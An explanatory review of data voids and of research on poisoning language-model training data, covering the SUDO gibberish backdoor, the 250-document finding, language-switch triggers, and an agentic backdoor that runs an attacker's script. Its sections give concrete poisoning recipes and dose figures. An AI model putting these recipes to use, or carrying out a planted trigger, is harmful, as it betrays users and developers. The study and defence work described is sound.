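# Data voids and data poisoning: how language models take in propaganda and planted web content

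## What a data void is and how web text reaches a language model

A data void is a topic or search term for which little or no reliable content exists. The idea comes from the study of search engines. When the web has almost nothing on a subject, whoever publishes a page about it can supply most of what a searcher finds. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini, have the same weakness because they learn from text collected on the web, and many also search the web while they answer.

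*Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs* (Guerra, Jobe and colleagues, 2026) introduces the problem with an imaginary case in which a parent asks a chatbot whether a supplement called "Ulvexa" is safe for a child. Someone invented the name to sell a hoax product, and the web contained nothing about it until that person's own pages went online. The chatbot searches the web, finds a few pages, all written by the seller, and gives a confident answer with a handful of citations. Even if it summarises those pages accurately, the parent still comes away with the seller's claims.

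### The concept and its two versions

Michael Golebiewski, who worked on Microsoft's search engine Bing, coined the term "data void" in May 2018. He and danah boyd, a Microsoft researcher who founded Data & Society, had been watching the practice behind it since 2016. As boyd recalls in Data & Society's *Making Sense of Data Voids* (2024), conspiracy theorists, hate groups and supplement salesmen were capturing search terms that few people used. Companies had long done something similar when they picked a rare word as a brand name. But these groups surrounded a term with many pages instead of steering people to a single website, so that a curious person could keep reading for a long time.

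*Data Voids* (Golebiewski and boyd, 2018), a short primer, gave the first account of data voids. It defined a void as a search term for which the web holds little relevant material, none, or material that is "deeply problematic". Its plainest example is Harrold-Oklaunion, a place in Texas with roughly 500 inhabitants. Bing and Google both reported tens of thousands of results for the name, but the first page was mostly text that weather and property services generate automatically for every town in the country. Almost nobody searched for the name, and anyone who wrote a few pages about the town and did a little search engine optimisation could easily have reached the first page.

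The words "deeply problematic" make the definition wider than the word "void" suggests. A term can return thousands of pages and still count as a void if none of them is any good. EC, Copeland and colleagues (2020), in *Filling the Data Void*, traced news coverage and searches around several known voids and also found that a breaking story usually produced a mixture of good and bad information, and rarely a true absence.

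The primer listed three types of void. Manipulators exploited two of them, one after breaking news events and the other around loaded search terms. In the third, search results reflected prejudice in society without anyone manipulating them. An image search for "CEO", for instance, returned dozens of white men, partly because most chief executives were white men, partly because stock photo agencies labelled their pictures that way, and partly because users clicked on what they expected to see. In February 2019, boyd (2019) listed four types in a talk, *The Fragmentation of Truth*. The full report, *Data Voids* (Golebiewski and boyd, 2019), published that October, listed five and no longer treated the passive type as a separate category. It also covered auto-play, auto-fill and trending topics in more depth, and described data voids as a security vulnerability that companies have to manage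 continually because there is no quick fix.

### Five types of void

Breaking news opens a void because searches for a name jump before reporters have published anything about it. In November 2017 a gunman attacked a church in Sutherland Springs, Texas. As far as boyd could tell from Google and Bing records, nobody had searched for the town in the previous two years, and the first people who did found property listings and census data. Far-right groups knew that search engines draw on Twitter and Reddit when they lack fresh pages, so they filled both sites with posts tying the gunman to Antifa, a loose movement of left-wing activists. They also used fake accounts to ask journalists leading questions. Newsweek reported on the effort under a headline that began "'Antifa' Responsible for Sutherland Springs Murders" and went on to attribute the claim to far-right media. Google cut the headline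 short, and by boyd's account, people who searched for the shooting saw it without the attribution for 72 hours.

Such a void closes by itself once news organisations have published enough on the topic, though not always in time. EC and colleagues found that the Washington Post and FactCheck.org corrected the Antifa story hours or days after searches had died down, while the San Antonio Express and a few blogs were quicker.

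Strategic new terms are phrases that manipulators coin or take over, then surround with their own content before pushing them into general use. The standard example is "crisis actors", which once meant people who play victims in emergency drills. After the 2012 shooting at Sandy Hook Elementary School, members of conspiracy forums applied the phrase to survivors and bereaved parents to suggest that the massacre was staged. The phrase took six years to reach national news, according to the summary of the 2019 report by the Resource Centre on Media Freedom in Europe. In February 2018, after a school shooting in Parkland, Florida, CNN's Anderson Cooper interviewed David Hogg, a survivor, so that Hogg could deny being a crisis actor. Searches for the term soared. According to the extracts in Nieman Lab's *Watch your language* (2019), people found conspiratorial material that had been accumulating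 for years, with almost no competing mainstream pages that used the phrase.

Data voids form slowly around outdated terms. Writers stop using a term long before people stop searching for it, and because search engines favour new pages, anyone who still publishes under the old term becomes more prominent in search results. Guerra and colleagues take the example of "social justice" from the 2019 report. Activists and institutions once wrote most of the content around the term, and hostile writers later attached it to the label "social justice warriors".

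A fragmented concept is a subject that people describe with two different sets of terms. During the Vatican's sexual misconduct scandal in the summer of 2018, searches for "Vatican sexual abuse" and "Vatican pedophiles" led to separate clusters of pages with different political slants, so people looking into the same events read different accounts. Problematic queries are questions that hardly any reliable author thinks to answer because the premise is absurd or hateful. When boyd gave her talk in 2019, the first YouTube result for "Did the Holocaust happen?" was a video by a Holocaust denier.

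Golebiewski and boyd thought search companies could deal with problematic queries and outdated terms much more easily than with breaking news or newly coined phrases. They expected all of these problems to be worse outside English, where there is less text to begin with. The boundaries between the types are loose. The primer lists "black on white crime", a phrase that white supremacists cultivated, under problematic search terms, while EC and colleagues list it among the strategic terms of the later typology. The whole scheme also rests on striking cases, which show that each kind of void occurs but not how often. Guerra and colleagues later planted test pages for all five types, but they measured how often the pages turned up in chatbots' answers, not how common the voids are.

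### Priming

A data void does no harm until somebody searches for it, and most people would never search for "Ulvexa" unprompted. The seller therefore has to spread the name first, a step called priming. They might join a parents' forum, write that nothing helped their child except Ulvexa, and urge the others to look it up. The method works only on questions that include the invented name, because a parent who asks which supplements are safe for children will find thousands of ordinary pages.

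News coverage can have the same effect on a larger scale. *Media Manipulation, Strategic Amplification, and Responsible Journalism* (boyd, 2018) argued that the people behind the phrase "crisis actors" never needed a journalist to endorse the idea. A denial served them just as well, because viewers who distrusted the news would hear the phrase, suspect a cover-up and search for it themselves. *Data Voids and Echo Chambers* (Tripodi and Moeller, 2025) compares the appeal of being told to "do your own research" to the way people value furniture more when they have assembled it themselves, because a claim feels truer to the person who found it. Its main example is "stop the steal", the slogan of those who denied the result of the 2020 US presidential election. Google's figures show small rises in searches for the slogan around the 2016 and 2018 elections, well before the peak. In the days before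 the attack on the US Capitol on January 6, 2021, Google completed "stop the" with "steal rally".

The effect of such searches on people is harder to establish. The gravest case in this literature is Dylann Roof, who murdered nine African American churchgoers in Charleston, South Carolina, in 2015. His manifesto traces his radicalisation to the day he typed "black on white crime" into Google and landed on a white supremacist site. But Roof is the only source for this claim. By his own account, he had already read about the killing of the Black teenager Trayvon Martin and immediately sided with the man who shot him, so his radicalisation may have been well under way before the search. In her 2024 retrospective, boyd warned against blaming algorithms for radicalising people and emphasised the isolation and state of mind that people bring to a search.

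### The training route

Web text reaches a language model by two routes. The first is training, which sets the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. Sadeddine, Maxwell and colleagues (2025) note in *Large Language Models as Search Engines* that today's models learn mainly from the web. A web page passes through several stages before it affects the weights.

Collecting web text for a language model begins with a crawl, in which a program follows links from page to page and saves a copy of each. The crawl may miss a page that nothing links to. Developers run their own crawlers and also use Common Crawl, a public archive of crawled pages that has supplied text for many training corpora. Extraction software then removes menus, advertisements and code and keeps what looks like the main text, so a comment at the foot of an article may or may not survive. Filters usually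 discard a large part of what is left: pages in the wrong language, spam, sites on a blocklist, and text that a quality classifier scores low. Most developers also remove duplicates, which can reduce a thousand copies of one article to a few or to one.

The remaining text is used for pretraining, the first and longest stage of training. The model repeatedly predicts the next fragment of a text, and the training program adjusts the model's weights slightly after each batch of predictions. If many documents state a claim, the model becomes more likely to produce it. If only a few documents mention a subject, no other text offsets what they claim. In post-training, developers then use much smaller sets of example conversations and ratings to turn the pretrained model into an assistant that answers questions and declines some requests. Post-training can change how likely the model is to repeat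 something it learned in pretraining, but it doesn't necessarily erase it.

Months can pass between the publication of a page and the release of a model that learned from it. The effect lasts as long as the model stays in use, whatever happens to the page. Sadeddine and colleagues make this point about personal data, noting that a model may still output someone's details after that person has taken them off the web. Users can't see which pages shaped an answer, because the weights don't record them and developers seldom disclose their training corpora in full.

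### The retrieval route

In the retrieval route, the system fetches pages while the user waits and adds their text to the prompt, without changing the model's weights. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation. When the parent asks about Ulvexa, the model first writes one or more search queries, and a search engine returns a ranked list of pages. The system picks some to read, may search again, writes an answer from what it has gathered, and then chooses which pages to cite. A planted page can drop out at any of these points, for example because the search engine never indexed it or the system picks another page instead.

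A data void makes a language model more likely to search the web, because a model whose training data contained nothing about a subject has little information in its weights to draw on. The same shortage of pages then limits what the search can find.

Planted content can reach users through retrieval within days. When Guerra and colleagues published pages on a website more than six years old, search engines indexed them within two days, and any user who then asked the right question might receive the content. The effect fades just as easily once the page disappears, loses its rank or faces competition from better pages. Breaking news therefore suits the retrieval route far better than the training route, since the void may open and close between two training runs. Rumours written in those first hours can still remain in a web archive and end up in a training corpus later. Claims about an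 invented supplement can reach a model by both routes, because nobody else has much reason to write about it.

Citations are meant to show users where a retrieved claim came from, but they list only a small share of the pages the model retrieves. Guerra and colleagues asked ChatGPT difficult research questions from a public benchmark and used its logs to see which pages it had fetched. Their analysis covered 229 pages that ChatGPT cited and 9,358 that it retrieved but did not cite. Most of the uncited pages probably contributed nothing, but an answer can paraphrase a page without linking to it, and the user cannot tell when that has happened.

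### What a written answer leaves out

A search for "Ulvexa" would return only a handful of links, perhaps all to unfamiliar sites, with none to a hospital, regulator or newspaper. A reader might notice that this was odd without opening any of them. A chatbot turns the same material into fluent paragraphs, in the format and tone it would use for aspirin, so the reader can no longer see how little evidence there is.

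*Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines* (2025) compared six AI search engines with traditional search on nearly 56,000 questions. The AI engines returned an average of 4.3 links per answer, against 10 from traditional search, and 37% of the domains they drew on did not appear in the traditional results. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) cites an experiment in which participants using AI search rarely clicked on the links, and suggests that links may make matters worse when readers take them as a sign of credibility.

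Chatbots refer to outside authorities much more often than they give readers a source to check. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) examined real chatbot conversations from 2023 to 2025. Among answers that contained a checkable claim or recommendation and drew a relevant reply from the user, 31.9% referred to research, reports, experts or some other outside authority, while 1.33% contained a written web address. The gap is probably smaller on screen, because the records do not preserve every source that an interface displayed. Many of the conversations also took place with older systems.

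The cues on a page of search results were already weak, and many searchers ignored them. Roof used an ordinary search engine, and the cues on the page did not put him off. According to Golebiewski and boyd, fewer than 3% of Bing queries led anyone past the first page, and search engines at the time never told users that there was too little information to go on. Google later added similar warnings. *Data Voids and Warning Banners on Google Search* documents three banners, for results that were low in quality, low in relevance or changing rapidly. However, Carnegie Mellon University reported that Google appears to have dropped the low-quality banner in August 2024 without announcing it. The chatbot removes the cues altogether, which matters most to careful readers who would have used them.

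### Gaps, exploits, bias and poisoning

Discussions of this subject often run together several things that differ in whether anyone intended them, and at whom the intention was directed.

A data void can form without anyone intending it, as happened with the lack of web content about Harrold-Oklaunion. When Donna Strickland won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 2018, she had no Wikipedia article because editors had deleted an earlier one, judging her not notable. Tripodi observes a connection between omissions like this and ChatGPT's lists of notable scientists, which name mostly men. She did not measure the connection, but the mechanism is plausible because developers rely heavily on Wikipedia for training.

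To exploit a data void, someone deliberately publishes content there so that people or models searching for the topic will find it. The groups that wrote about Sutherland Springs in 2017 were targeting journalists and Google users rather than AI systems, but the same method now also works on chatbots that search the web.

Biased text written for human readers can also influence a model without anyone intending it to. A government that scripts or curates the news wants to persuade its public, but crawlers copy the articles along with everything else, and a model trained on them may pick up their slant.

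"LLM grooming" is an alleged tactic in which propagandists flood the web with material so that language models will absorb it in training or retrieve it when they answer. The term depends on an intent to influence models, which is the hardest part to prove because an article written for a chatbot can look exactly like one written for people. The most frequent target of the accusation is the Pravda network, a group of websites that republish pro-Kremlin material in many languages and draw few human readers. A propaganda claim in a chatbot's answer does not prove this intent, because a data void that nobody deliberately created, or an article written for people, could produce the same answer.

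Data poisoning is narrower. It means deliberately adding or altering training data to change a model's behaviour. Because it works only through training, Guerra and colleagues, who study retrieval, leave it out of their experiments. A poisoner may want the model to repeat a false claim whenever the subject comes up, or may want to create a backdoor, which is a behaviour the model shows only when the prompt contains a particular word or phrase, called the trigger. A model with a backdoor can behave normally on every other prompt, so a developer who tests it without knowing the trigger may find nothing wrong.

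## Training experiments with a hidden trigger

Developers seldom publish their training data, so researchers cannot tell from a finished chatbot how much planted text it takes to change a model. Instead, they train their own models with a known amount of poisoned text in the data and test what the models do afterwards. Many of these experiments use backdoors because researchers can easily measure the effect by giving the model the same prompt with and without the trigger and comparing the answers. A trigger also resembles a data void because hardly any other documents contain it, so nearly everything the model learns about it comes from the planted text.

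### The percentage assumption

Earlier work on poisoned pretraining data measured the poison as a share of the whole dataset. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) trained models with between 604 million and 7 billion parameters (weights) on 100 billion tokens, the word fragments that models read. In most runs, poisoned documents made up 0.1% of those tokens, or 100 million.

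The team tried four attacks. Three were backdoors, which made the model write gibberish, repeat private text from its prompt, or comply with harmful requests. The fourth planted an opinion without any trigger. The gibberish attack is called "denial of service" because it makes the model useless. The poisoned documents imitated chat transcripts in which a user's message contained the trigger and the reply showed the behaviour. After pretraining, they gave every model ordinary post-training, first on example conversations and then on pairs of better and worse answers.

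The denial-of-service backdoor survived all of this. With the trigger in the prompt, poisoned models answered up to 100% of prompts with gibberish, and without it their text looked no different from a clean model's. Zhang and colleagues then lowered the poisoning rate tenfold at a time, and the attack still clearly worked at 0.001%, or 1 million tokens.

However, all of their models trained on the same 100 billion tokens, so a rate of 0.001% always meant the same amount of poisoned text, and the runs could not show whether the rate or the amount mattered. This matters in practice because developers train larger models on more text. If an attacker needs to poison 0.1% of the data, every additional trillion tokens of training text requires another billion poisoned tokens, and the largest models are the hardest to poison. If a fixed number of documents is enough, an attacker needs no more of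 them for a larger corpus and has more places to put them.

### Seventy-two models

To separate the two, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, varied the amount of clean text while holding the number of poisoned documents fixed. The team came mainly from the UK government's AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. They pretrained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. Each model trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, a ratio called "Chinchilla-optimal" and meant to make the best use of a given computing budget, so the smallest trained on 12 billion tokens and the largest on 260 billion.

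The team also trained the two smaller models on half and twice the usual amount of text, which gave eight combinations of model and dataset. For each combination, they trained versions with 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents inserted at random positions, and they repeated each version with three different random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger (the word SUDO in angle brackets) and then 400 to 900 random tokens. A model that learned the association would write normally until the trigger appeared, then produce nonsense.

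Souly and colleagues measured nonsense by its perplexity, a score for how improbable a text is according to a language model. If the model assigns the N tokens of a text the probabilities p₁ to p_N, the perplexity is exp(−(ln p₁ + … + ln p_N)/N), the inverse of their geometric mean. A text whose tokens each had a probability of one in 20 would score 20. Gibberish scores much higher because its tokens are so improbable. The researchers had each model continue 300 test passages with and without the trigger, and calculated how much the trigger raised the perplexity. They counted a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack because the text had noticeably deteriorated by then. That threshold is a judgement made by eye, but a somewhat different one would give the same result, as every model trained with 250 poisoned documents ended above 200.

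The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, which is more than the recipe implies, presumably because the models' own vocabulary splits random strings into more tokens. At that length, 250 documents contain 420,000 tokens. That is 0.00016% of the 260 billion tokens the 13-billion-parameter model trained on, and 0.0035% of the 12 billion for the 600-million-parameter model. The last column of the table gives approximate values from the charts that Anthropic published with the study.

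| Model size (parameters) | Training tokens | Share taken by 250 poisoned documents | Rise in perplexity late in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | about 240 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% | 410–520 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 400–500 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 400–500 |

The share of poisoned data did not decide the outcome. The smallest model's share was about 22 times the largest model's, but its backdoor appeared last, about three quarters of the way through training, and had the weakest effect. With 500 documents, the four sizes gave similar results, all finishing with a rise of between 355 and 460. At the 0.1% rate that Zhang and colleagues mostly used, the largest model's data would have contained 260 million poisoned tokens, or about 155,000 documents of this length.

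One hundred poisoned documents failed to plant the trigger in models of any size. The charts show that the gibberish began after the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models had trained on about 100 to 125 poisoned documents, the 2-billion-parameter model on 100 to 200, and the smallest on 150 to 250. The runs with 100 documents may have fallen only slightly short of the number needed, and 250 was the next higher number the team tried. The number needed can fairly be called "near-constant", since it varies by perhaps a factor of two across the models while the poisoned share of the training data varies by a factor of more than 20.

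The runs with half and twice the usual text are an important check because they vary the amount of clean data without changing the model. In these runs too, the gibberish began after about the same number of poisoned documents. But the amount of text varied only fourfold, and the team ran this check only on the two smaller model sizes.

All the poisoned documents were of roughly similar length, so the experiment doesn't show whether the effect depends on the number of documents or the number of tokens. Anthropic remarks that an attacker who could guarantee the inclusion of one poisoned web page could always make that page bigger. None of the 72 runs tested whether a single page of 420,000 tokens would have the same effect as 250 pages of ordinary length. Measured in tokens, the result fits the earlier one from Zhang and colleagues, who found a clear effect at 1 million tokens but not at 100,000.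 The threshold for Souly and colleagues lies between 168,000 and 420,000. The agreement is only rough because the two teams wrote different kinds of documents.

### From English to German

Gibberish is about as crude as a backdoor's output can be, so Souly and colleagues also tested a trigger that makes the model switch from English to German. To avoid full training runs, they used Pythia, a family of open models whose developers released copies saved at many points during training. They took the 6.9-billion-parameter model from halfway through pretraining and resumed training with poisoned text mixed in. Each poisoned sample contained a trigger of three invented, Latin-sounding words at a random place, followed by 300 tokens of German. The team then measured how often the model switched language after the trigger, and checked that it stayed in English without the trigger and after similar-looking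 words.

Over 300 training steps, the researchers varied the poisoning rate from 0.1% to 5%. Models that had trained on the same number of poisoned samples switched to German about equally often, whatever the rate. These rates are hundreds of times higher than those in the 72 main runs. The German experiment therefore extends the principle to a new behaviour and to higher poisoning rates, but it doesn't show that 250 documents would be enough to cause the switch.

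Pythia trains on batches of 1,024 samples and updates its weights once per batch. Souly and colleagues inserted batches containing 10%, 25% or 50% poisoned samples at every step, every second step or every fifth step. The model needed somewhat more poisoned samples in total when each poisoned batch contained more of them, but at a given density the interval between these batches hardly mattered.

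In a further test, the researchers took three copies of Pythia, saved after 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 batches, and trained each on batches of only poisoned samples. All three switched language reliably after four such batches, even though the last copy had already trained on four times as much clean text as the first. Four batches contain about 4,000 poisoned samples, far more than 250, so the number required depends heavily on how the samples are spread out.

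### The same pattern in fine-tuning

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished or nearly finished model on a much smaller dataset. People who plant web pages cannot normally reach that data, so these experiments matter here mainly as another test of whether an attack depends on the number of poisoned examples or on their share of the training data. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger followed them. Raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the number of poisoned examples the attack needed.

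They summarised these runs in a formula that gives the success rate as 0.86 · n^(−0.86^β), where n is the size of the dataset and β is the number of poisoned examples. By this formula, a 50% success rate requires about 17 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 and about 20 in a dataset of 100,000. The required number grows only with the logarithm of the logarithm of n. The team acknowledges that other formulas could fit the same points about equally well, and small changes in the data can produce a different equation. For the pretraining runs with Pythia, the best fit did not depend on the size of the dataset.

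The team also fine-tuned GPT-3.5-turbo, an older OpenAI model, through the company's public service and got similar results. Between 50 and 90 poisoned examples were enough to make the model switch to German after the trigger more than 80% of the time, whether the dataset held 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples.

The number of poisoned examples needed was much more sensitive to the training settings than to the size of the corpus. The learning rate controls how far each batch moves the weights. When the team lowered it by a factor of 16, the number needed for 80% success rose from 20 to 90. The order of the examples also mattered. In the Llama runs, poisoned examples at the start of fine-tuning were mostly ineffective once thousands of clean examples had followed them, while those at the end worked well if there were at least 100. The number needed can therefore change when a developer alters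 the training recipe, which outsiders usually don't know.

### Why the number might stay constant

Souly and colleagues offer two hypotheses. The first is that larger models learn from fewer examples. A larger model trains on more clean text, which should dilute the poison, but it also learns more from each poisoned document, and the two effects may roughly cancel out. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) lends this some support. When two sizes of the open model Qwen 2.5 were fine-tuned, the version with 7 billion parameters needed fewer poisoned examples than the one with 1.5 billion. The evidence is thin, with only one to four runs for each setting. There also seems to be less dilution to offset than the hypothesis assumes, because changing the amount of clean text fourfold made little difference even when the size of the model stayed the same.

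Their second hypothesis is that a model may need a certain number of separate weight updates that include poison before it picks up the behaviour, however much poison each update contains. That would explain the wasted poison in densely poisoned batches. In the 72 main runs, the poisoned documents were spread so thinly that nearly every one would have fallen in a separate update, so the number of poisoned documents was almost the same as the number of poisoned updates.

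Clean text may fail to dilute a backdoor because it almost never contains the trigger and so gives the model no contrary examples. Recent work indicates that it can even help the attacker. In *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on examples of cheating that all carried an instruction saying the only goal was to pass the grading script. Trained on these alone, the model gave misaligned answers about 7% of the time, no more than a model without this fine-tuning. When the team mixed in clean examples with an ordinary instruction, until only 20% of the data was poisoned, the rate rose to 16% with the grading instruction present and did not change without it.

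Clarke and colleagues propose that when a model is trained only on poisoned examples, nothing in the data shows whether the bad behaviour belongs to the task or to the trigger, because the two always occur together. Clean examples of the same task show that it does not belong to the task. They used small models and purpose-built datasets, so the effect may be modest or absent in pretraining. The result is still a reason to doubt both simple rules, since the same poisoned examples had different effects depending on the clean text around them.

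*Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) analyses a single artificial neuron simple enough to solve exactly. The attacker adds a trigger pattern to a share π of one class of training examples and gives them the wrong label. If the neuron's features are fixed in advance, the trigger strength needed for a successful attack scales as π^(−1/2), so an attacker who poisons a hundredth as many examples needs a trigger ten times as strong. If the neuron can learn new features during training, it develops one that detects the trigger. The required strength then scales as π^(−1/4), and the same reduction in poisoned examples requires a trigger only about 3.2 times as strong. In both cases, accuracy on clean data hardly changes.

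Networks trained on artificial data and three standard sets of small images behaved as the theory predicts. Seddik and Seddik call the result consistent with the findings on language models, and it suggests why a network that learns its own features would be easy to backdoor. However, the theory does not predict that a constant number of poisoned documents is enough. The required strength still rises as the poisoned share of the data falls, and because the theory assumes unlimited data, it covers only shares, not numbers of documents.

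### General damage and the poisoning rate

Poison can also make a model slightly worse in general, even without the trigger, and this damage does depend on the poisoning rate. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) trained pairs of models with the same design, amount of text and training schedule, but poisoned one model's data at a rate ε. They measured the relative increase in that model's perplexity on clean text, Δ = P_poisoned/P_clean − 1, and found that it roughly followed a power law, Δ ≈ C·ε^a. The exponent a was not a whole number, and it changed with model size and training length.

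Their theory is meant to explain the fractional exponent. A well-trained model sits near the bottom of a smooth valley, where height represents its error on clean text. A little poison shifts the model sideways by an amount proportional to ε. Because the valley is flat at the bottom, the error rises only with ε², so halving the poison would cut the damage to a quarter. Halder and colleagues prove that smooth models of this kind always produce whole-number powers, so a fractional exponent requires something that is not smooth.

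They propose that it comes from rare examples that carry a lot of information. Limiting the influence of extreme examples during training keeps out some of the poison but also loses some of the rare good examples, and the best compromise depends on the amount of poison. They work this out for a regression problem in which a number q describes how quickly examples become rarer as they get more extreme. The exponent is q/(q + 2) when the number of dimensions grows in proportion to the data, and 2 − 2/q when data is abundant. For q = 4, these are about 0.67 and 1.5. Simulations agree with both formulas, but applying them to real language models requires a further assumption about how those models train.

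These results do not conflict with the near-constant number of poisoned documents, because the two lines of work measure different things. Δ is the loss of quality on clean text, where a model with a backdoor behaves normally. Halder and colleagues say that they do not measure whether a trigger works, and they use higher poisoning rates than the backdoor studies do. A few hundred poisoned documents can leave a model's general quality almost unchanged, so a developer who tracked only that quality could miss a backdoor.

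### Whether a backdoor survives further training

A backdoor matters to users only if it remains in the model they use. The Pythia backdoor faded slowly when Souly and colleagues continued pretraining on clean text for at least 1,700 more steps, and the rate depended on how they had mixed in the poison. One version's backdoor weakened faster than another's at first but was the stronger of the two after 3,000 steps. With only three versions to compare, the team drew no general rule.

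Training aimed at the behaviour worked much better. The team wrote 2,000 examples in which a user asks a question in German and the model answers in English, as a stand-in for the safety training that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests. This cut the backdoor's success rate in Pythia almost to zero. In GPT-3.5-turbo, about 100 examples cut it to below 30%. But these examples directly contradicted what the backdoor training had taught. A developer who did not know about the backdoor would write such examples only if ordinary post-training already discouraged the hidden behaviour.

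Zhang and colleagues' results follow this pattern. Their gibberish backdoor survived post-training, which contains nothing about how to respond to an unknown trigger. Their jailbreak backdoor did not survive, possibly because post-training includes many examples of refusing harmful requests. They offer another possible reason, that their models had too little training to learn such a complicated behaviour. When the trigger was present, these models often produced incoherent text instead of harmful answers.

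*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence so far that a harmful backdoor can last. The researchers pretrained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poisoned, and then trained each model to act as an agent that carries out requests by running commands on a computer. All the post-training data was clean. The backdoor made the agent download and run a script from an address the attacker controls. In one version, the trigger was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which could appear in a user's own request.

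The team gave the agent 32 attempts at each prompt and used a generous measure, counting the attack as successful if the command appeared in at least one attempt. The attack succeeded on 92.7% of prompts with the 4-billion-parameter model at the end of post-training, almost the same rate as after the first stage. The rates for the two smaller models were 51.9% and 13.1%. When the trigger was a rare string of characters inside an unrelated task, the attack succeeded on only 10.5% of prompts with the largest model. On general benchmarks after pretraining, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5%, compared with 58.3% for a clean one.

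The form of the documents had a large effect. Some imitated conversations in which the agent obeys the trigger, as in the work of Zhang and colleagues. Others stated as fact, in ordinary prose, that the trigger calls for the command. With the file-path trigger, the attack's success rate on the 4-billion-parameter model was 3.2% for the conversations and 92.7% for the prose. Hu and colleagues suggest, as one possible explanation, that post-training easily overwrites an imitated reply but leaves a false belief in place.

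### How far the 250-document result reaches

The study by Hu and colleagues also shows that 250 poisoned documents are not enough for every backdoor. They lowered the poisoning rate for the 4-billion-parameter model with the rare-string trigger, with one run at each rate. The attack's success fell from 20% of prompts at a rate of 0.1% to 0.8% at 0.01% and 1.4% at 0.0005%. The last two results are out of order, probably because of noise. The lowest rate still amounted to 2,500 documents with about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than the 420,000 tokens that were enough to produce gibberish in every model of the earlier study. Making a model run a specific command after full post-training evidently takes far more poison than making it write nonsense straight after pretraining.

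This study did not repeat the central comparison either. All three of its models trained on the same amount of text, as in the 2024 study, so it cannot separate the effect of the number of poisoned documents from the effect of their share of the training data. It is also not fully independent, since Javier Rando and Nicholas Carlini co-wrote all three pretraining studies. The low-rate results bear on a question that Souly and colleagues had left open, whether more complex behaviours need more poisoned data. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) makes the same distinction between simple and complex behaviours, noting that a model that writes gibberish is very different from one that steals data.

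The experiments are also limited in scale. Davies and Gal (2025), two members of the team, described the finding as holding "regardless of model size or training data volume", but the experiments went only up to 13 billion parameters and 260 billion tokens. Today's leading models are far larger, and developers train them on trillions of tokens. In a corpus of 10 trillion tokens, 250 documents of the same length would make up about 0.000004% of the text, nearly 40 times less than the lowest share at which the attack worked for Souly and colleagues. Nothing in their results suggests that the effect is about to break down, and Hu and colleagues found that larger models were easier to backdoor. But both teams leave the question open for production-scale models, and the 2026 follow-up tested harder behaviours on smaller models.

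In all three pretraining studies, the researchers put the poisoned documents directly into the training data, whereas someone who plants text on the web first has to get it through crawling and filtering. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026), by Graf and colleagues, estimates that an attacker would have to try to plant between 100,000 and 1 million pages to get 250 documents into a corpus. In defending its decision to publish, Anthropic similarly argues that the difficulty of getting any documents into the data already limited attackers more than the number they needed.

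The backdoor's trigger, SUDO, had no other meaning in the training data, so 250 documents could define it without being contradicted. Propaganda about a war or an election has no secret trigger, and its false claims must compete with whatever else the training data contains on the subject. The number 250 therefore applies best to subjects that almost nobody else has written about.

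## Training experiments with planted claims and no trigger

A propagandist wants to change a model's answers to ordinary questions, such as who started a war or whether a vaccine is safe. People who ask these questions won't type a secret trigger, so the planted text has to affect the answer to any prompt about the subject, no matter how much other text about it the model was trained on. A few hundred articles praising Boeing, for example, are a tiny part of the text about Boeing on the web.

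### Preferences between rivals

The fourth attack that Zhang and colleagues tried in 2024, belief manipulation, was an early test of planting claims without a trigger. They wrote 50 comparisons between competing products, such as HP and Epson printers, and 50 factual comparisons. They chose the favoured product at random but always favoured the wrong answer on facts, such as that Mont Blanc is taller than Everest or that a hippopotamus weighs more than an elephant. For each comparison, they put 40 questions into poisoned documents laid out as chats and kept another 10 for testing.

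The poison made up 0.1% of the 100 billion training tokens, with about 1 million tokens for each comparison. After full post-training, the models still leaned towards the planted side in comparisons of both products and facts. One 7-billion-parameter model answered that Texas is slightly smaller than California and made up areas for both. The team reported the size of the shift only in charts. It tried lower poisoning rates only with the gibberish backdoor, so the study doesn't show how little text is enough to produce this shift.

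*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* used three of these product comparisons and varied the amount of planted text. Graf and colleagues trained a separate set of models for each comparison, with planted text that favoured Citroën over Renault, Boeing over Airbus, or Pfizer over Moderna. For each pair, they wrote 60 short questions with answers that gave various reasons for the preference, such as safety, cost or comfort. They trained on 40 and tested on the other 20. The models had 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters and trained on about 40 tokens of web text per parameter, twice the Chinchilla-optimal amount. The planted text made up 0.001%, 0.01% or 0.1% of the tokens. Post-training used only clean example conversations.

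To measure the effect, the team copied each held-out answer and swapped the two company names in the copy. The preference score is the percentage of these pairs in which a model gives a higher probability to the version that favours the planted side. A model with no preference would score 50%, but clean models scored slightly higher, so the effect of poisoning is best measured by the difference in score between a poisoned model and a clean one of the same size.

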